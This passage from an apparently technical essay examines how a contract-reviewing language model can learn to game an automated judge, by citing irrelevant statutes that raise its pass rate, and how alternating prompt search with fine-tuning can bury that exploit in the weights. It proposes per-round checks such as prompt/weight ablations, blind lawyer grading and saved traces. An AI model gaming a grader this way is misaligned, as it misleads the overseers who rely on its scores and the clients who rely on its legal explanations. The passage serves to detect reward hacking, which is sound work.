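Suppose the original contract reviewer cites an irrelevant statute in 5% of its explanations. Using the pass rates from the odds model, 62% of its explanations pass. An instruction that raises the citation rate to 95% would raise the pass rate to 93%, so a search would almost certainly keep it. The engineers then remove the prompt and fine-tune on the outputs, and the new model cites irrelevant statutes 90% of the time without the instruction. Its pass rate is now 91.5%, and restoring the instruction would add less than two points. The next search could easily select a prompt that doesn't mention statutes, but the model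 would still have the exploit in its weights.

Biddulph and Carroll noticed a version of this problem when a model already skipped its self-criticism, so there was little reason for GEPA to add an instruction to skip it. Engineers who alternate between prompt search and fine-tuning would create this situation themselves.

A clean prompt in the second round is weak evidence that the model is free of the exploit. Comparing the seed prompt with the optimised one may not help either, because the tuned model would produce the exploit with both, and there may be no suspicious instructions left to delete. The engineers need to compare the tuned model with the original one, and to keep the prompts and traces from every round so that they can find the round in which a behaviour began.

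The engineers could also try to turn the hidden behaviour back into text. Biddulph and Carroll helped GEPA find effective prompts by showing it example outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The engineers could likewise give GEPA some of the tuned reviewer's explanations and have it search for a prompt that makes the original reviewer behave similarly. An instruction to cite statutes might then reappear, although some learned habits may be hard to put into words.

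Leaving the prompts in place during training might keep more of the behaviour visible. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated GEPA with reinforcement learning and trained the model with several of GEPA's prompts in place. At the same reward, the model's KL divergence from the original was up to 70% lower than with reinforcement learning alone. This suggests that the prompts supplied some of the behaviour that the weights would otherwise have had to learn. Whether exploits would also stay in the prompts is unknown.

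### What to measure in each round

To find out where their gains came from, Tiwari and colleagues also tested the original and trained weights, each with the original and evolved prompts. On a difficult fact-checking task, the trained weights alone scored 11.6%, the evolved prompts alone 10.6%, and the two together 21.2%. On maths problems, almost all the gain came from the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%.

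The engineers could use the same four combinations to locate an exploit by counting exploits instead of correct answers. If irrelevant statutes were common only with the optimised prompt, restoring the plain prompt would mostly fix the problem. If they were also common with the tuned weights and a plain prompt, fine-tuning would have trained the exploit into the weights.

For the contract reviewer, a reasonable set of checks for each round would be:

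1. Run the four combinations on new clauses, always using the very first model and prompt as the baseline.
2. Have lawyers grade a random sample of explanations blind, and calculate how much the proxy gap has grown since the start.
3. Save the failed traces as well as the passing ones, and estimate the exploit share before the filter, after the filter, and again after fine-tuning.
4. Estimate how often exploits and honest explanations pass the filter.
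5. Count how many different openings, phrases and lines of argument appear in the kept traces, since a loss of variety makes recovery harder.
6. After any repair to the judge, run a new prompt search and look for a different exploit.

The third check can show which stage is making the problem worse. If the exploit is more common with the optimised prompts than with the seed prompts, that suggests the search is responsible. If it is more common after filtering than before, that suggests the judge is. If the tuned model, given a plain prompt, uses the exploit more often than its training data did, fine-tuning has strengthened the behaviour beyond what imitation alone would produce.

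The fourth check is difficult when exploits are rare. If 4% of outputs are exploits, a random sample of 200 would contain about eight, too few to estimate their pass rate precisely. The engineers could get a better estimate by adding irrelevant statutes to a few hundred honest explanations, as in the test for shared blind spots. They could then use *a*/*b* to predict the next round's exploit share and compare it with the actual figure.

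Each round needs its own test clauses. With 1,000 clauses for five rounds, the engineers could use 200 per round and pool the results to look for a slow trend. If the judge's score keeps rising while the lawyers' grades stay flat or fall, the engineers should stop the loop, repair the judge, and restart from the last weights that passed the lawyers' checks, or from the original model.
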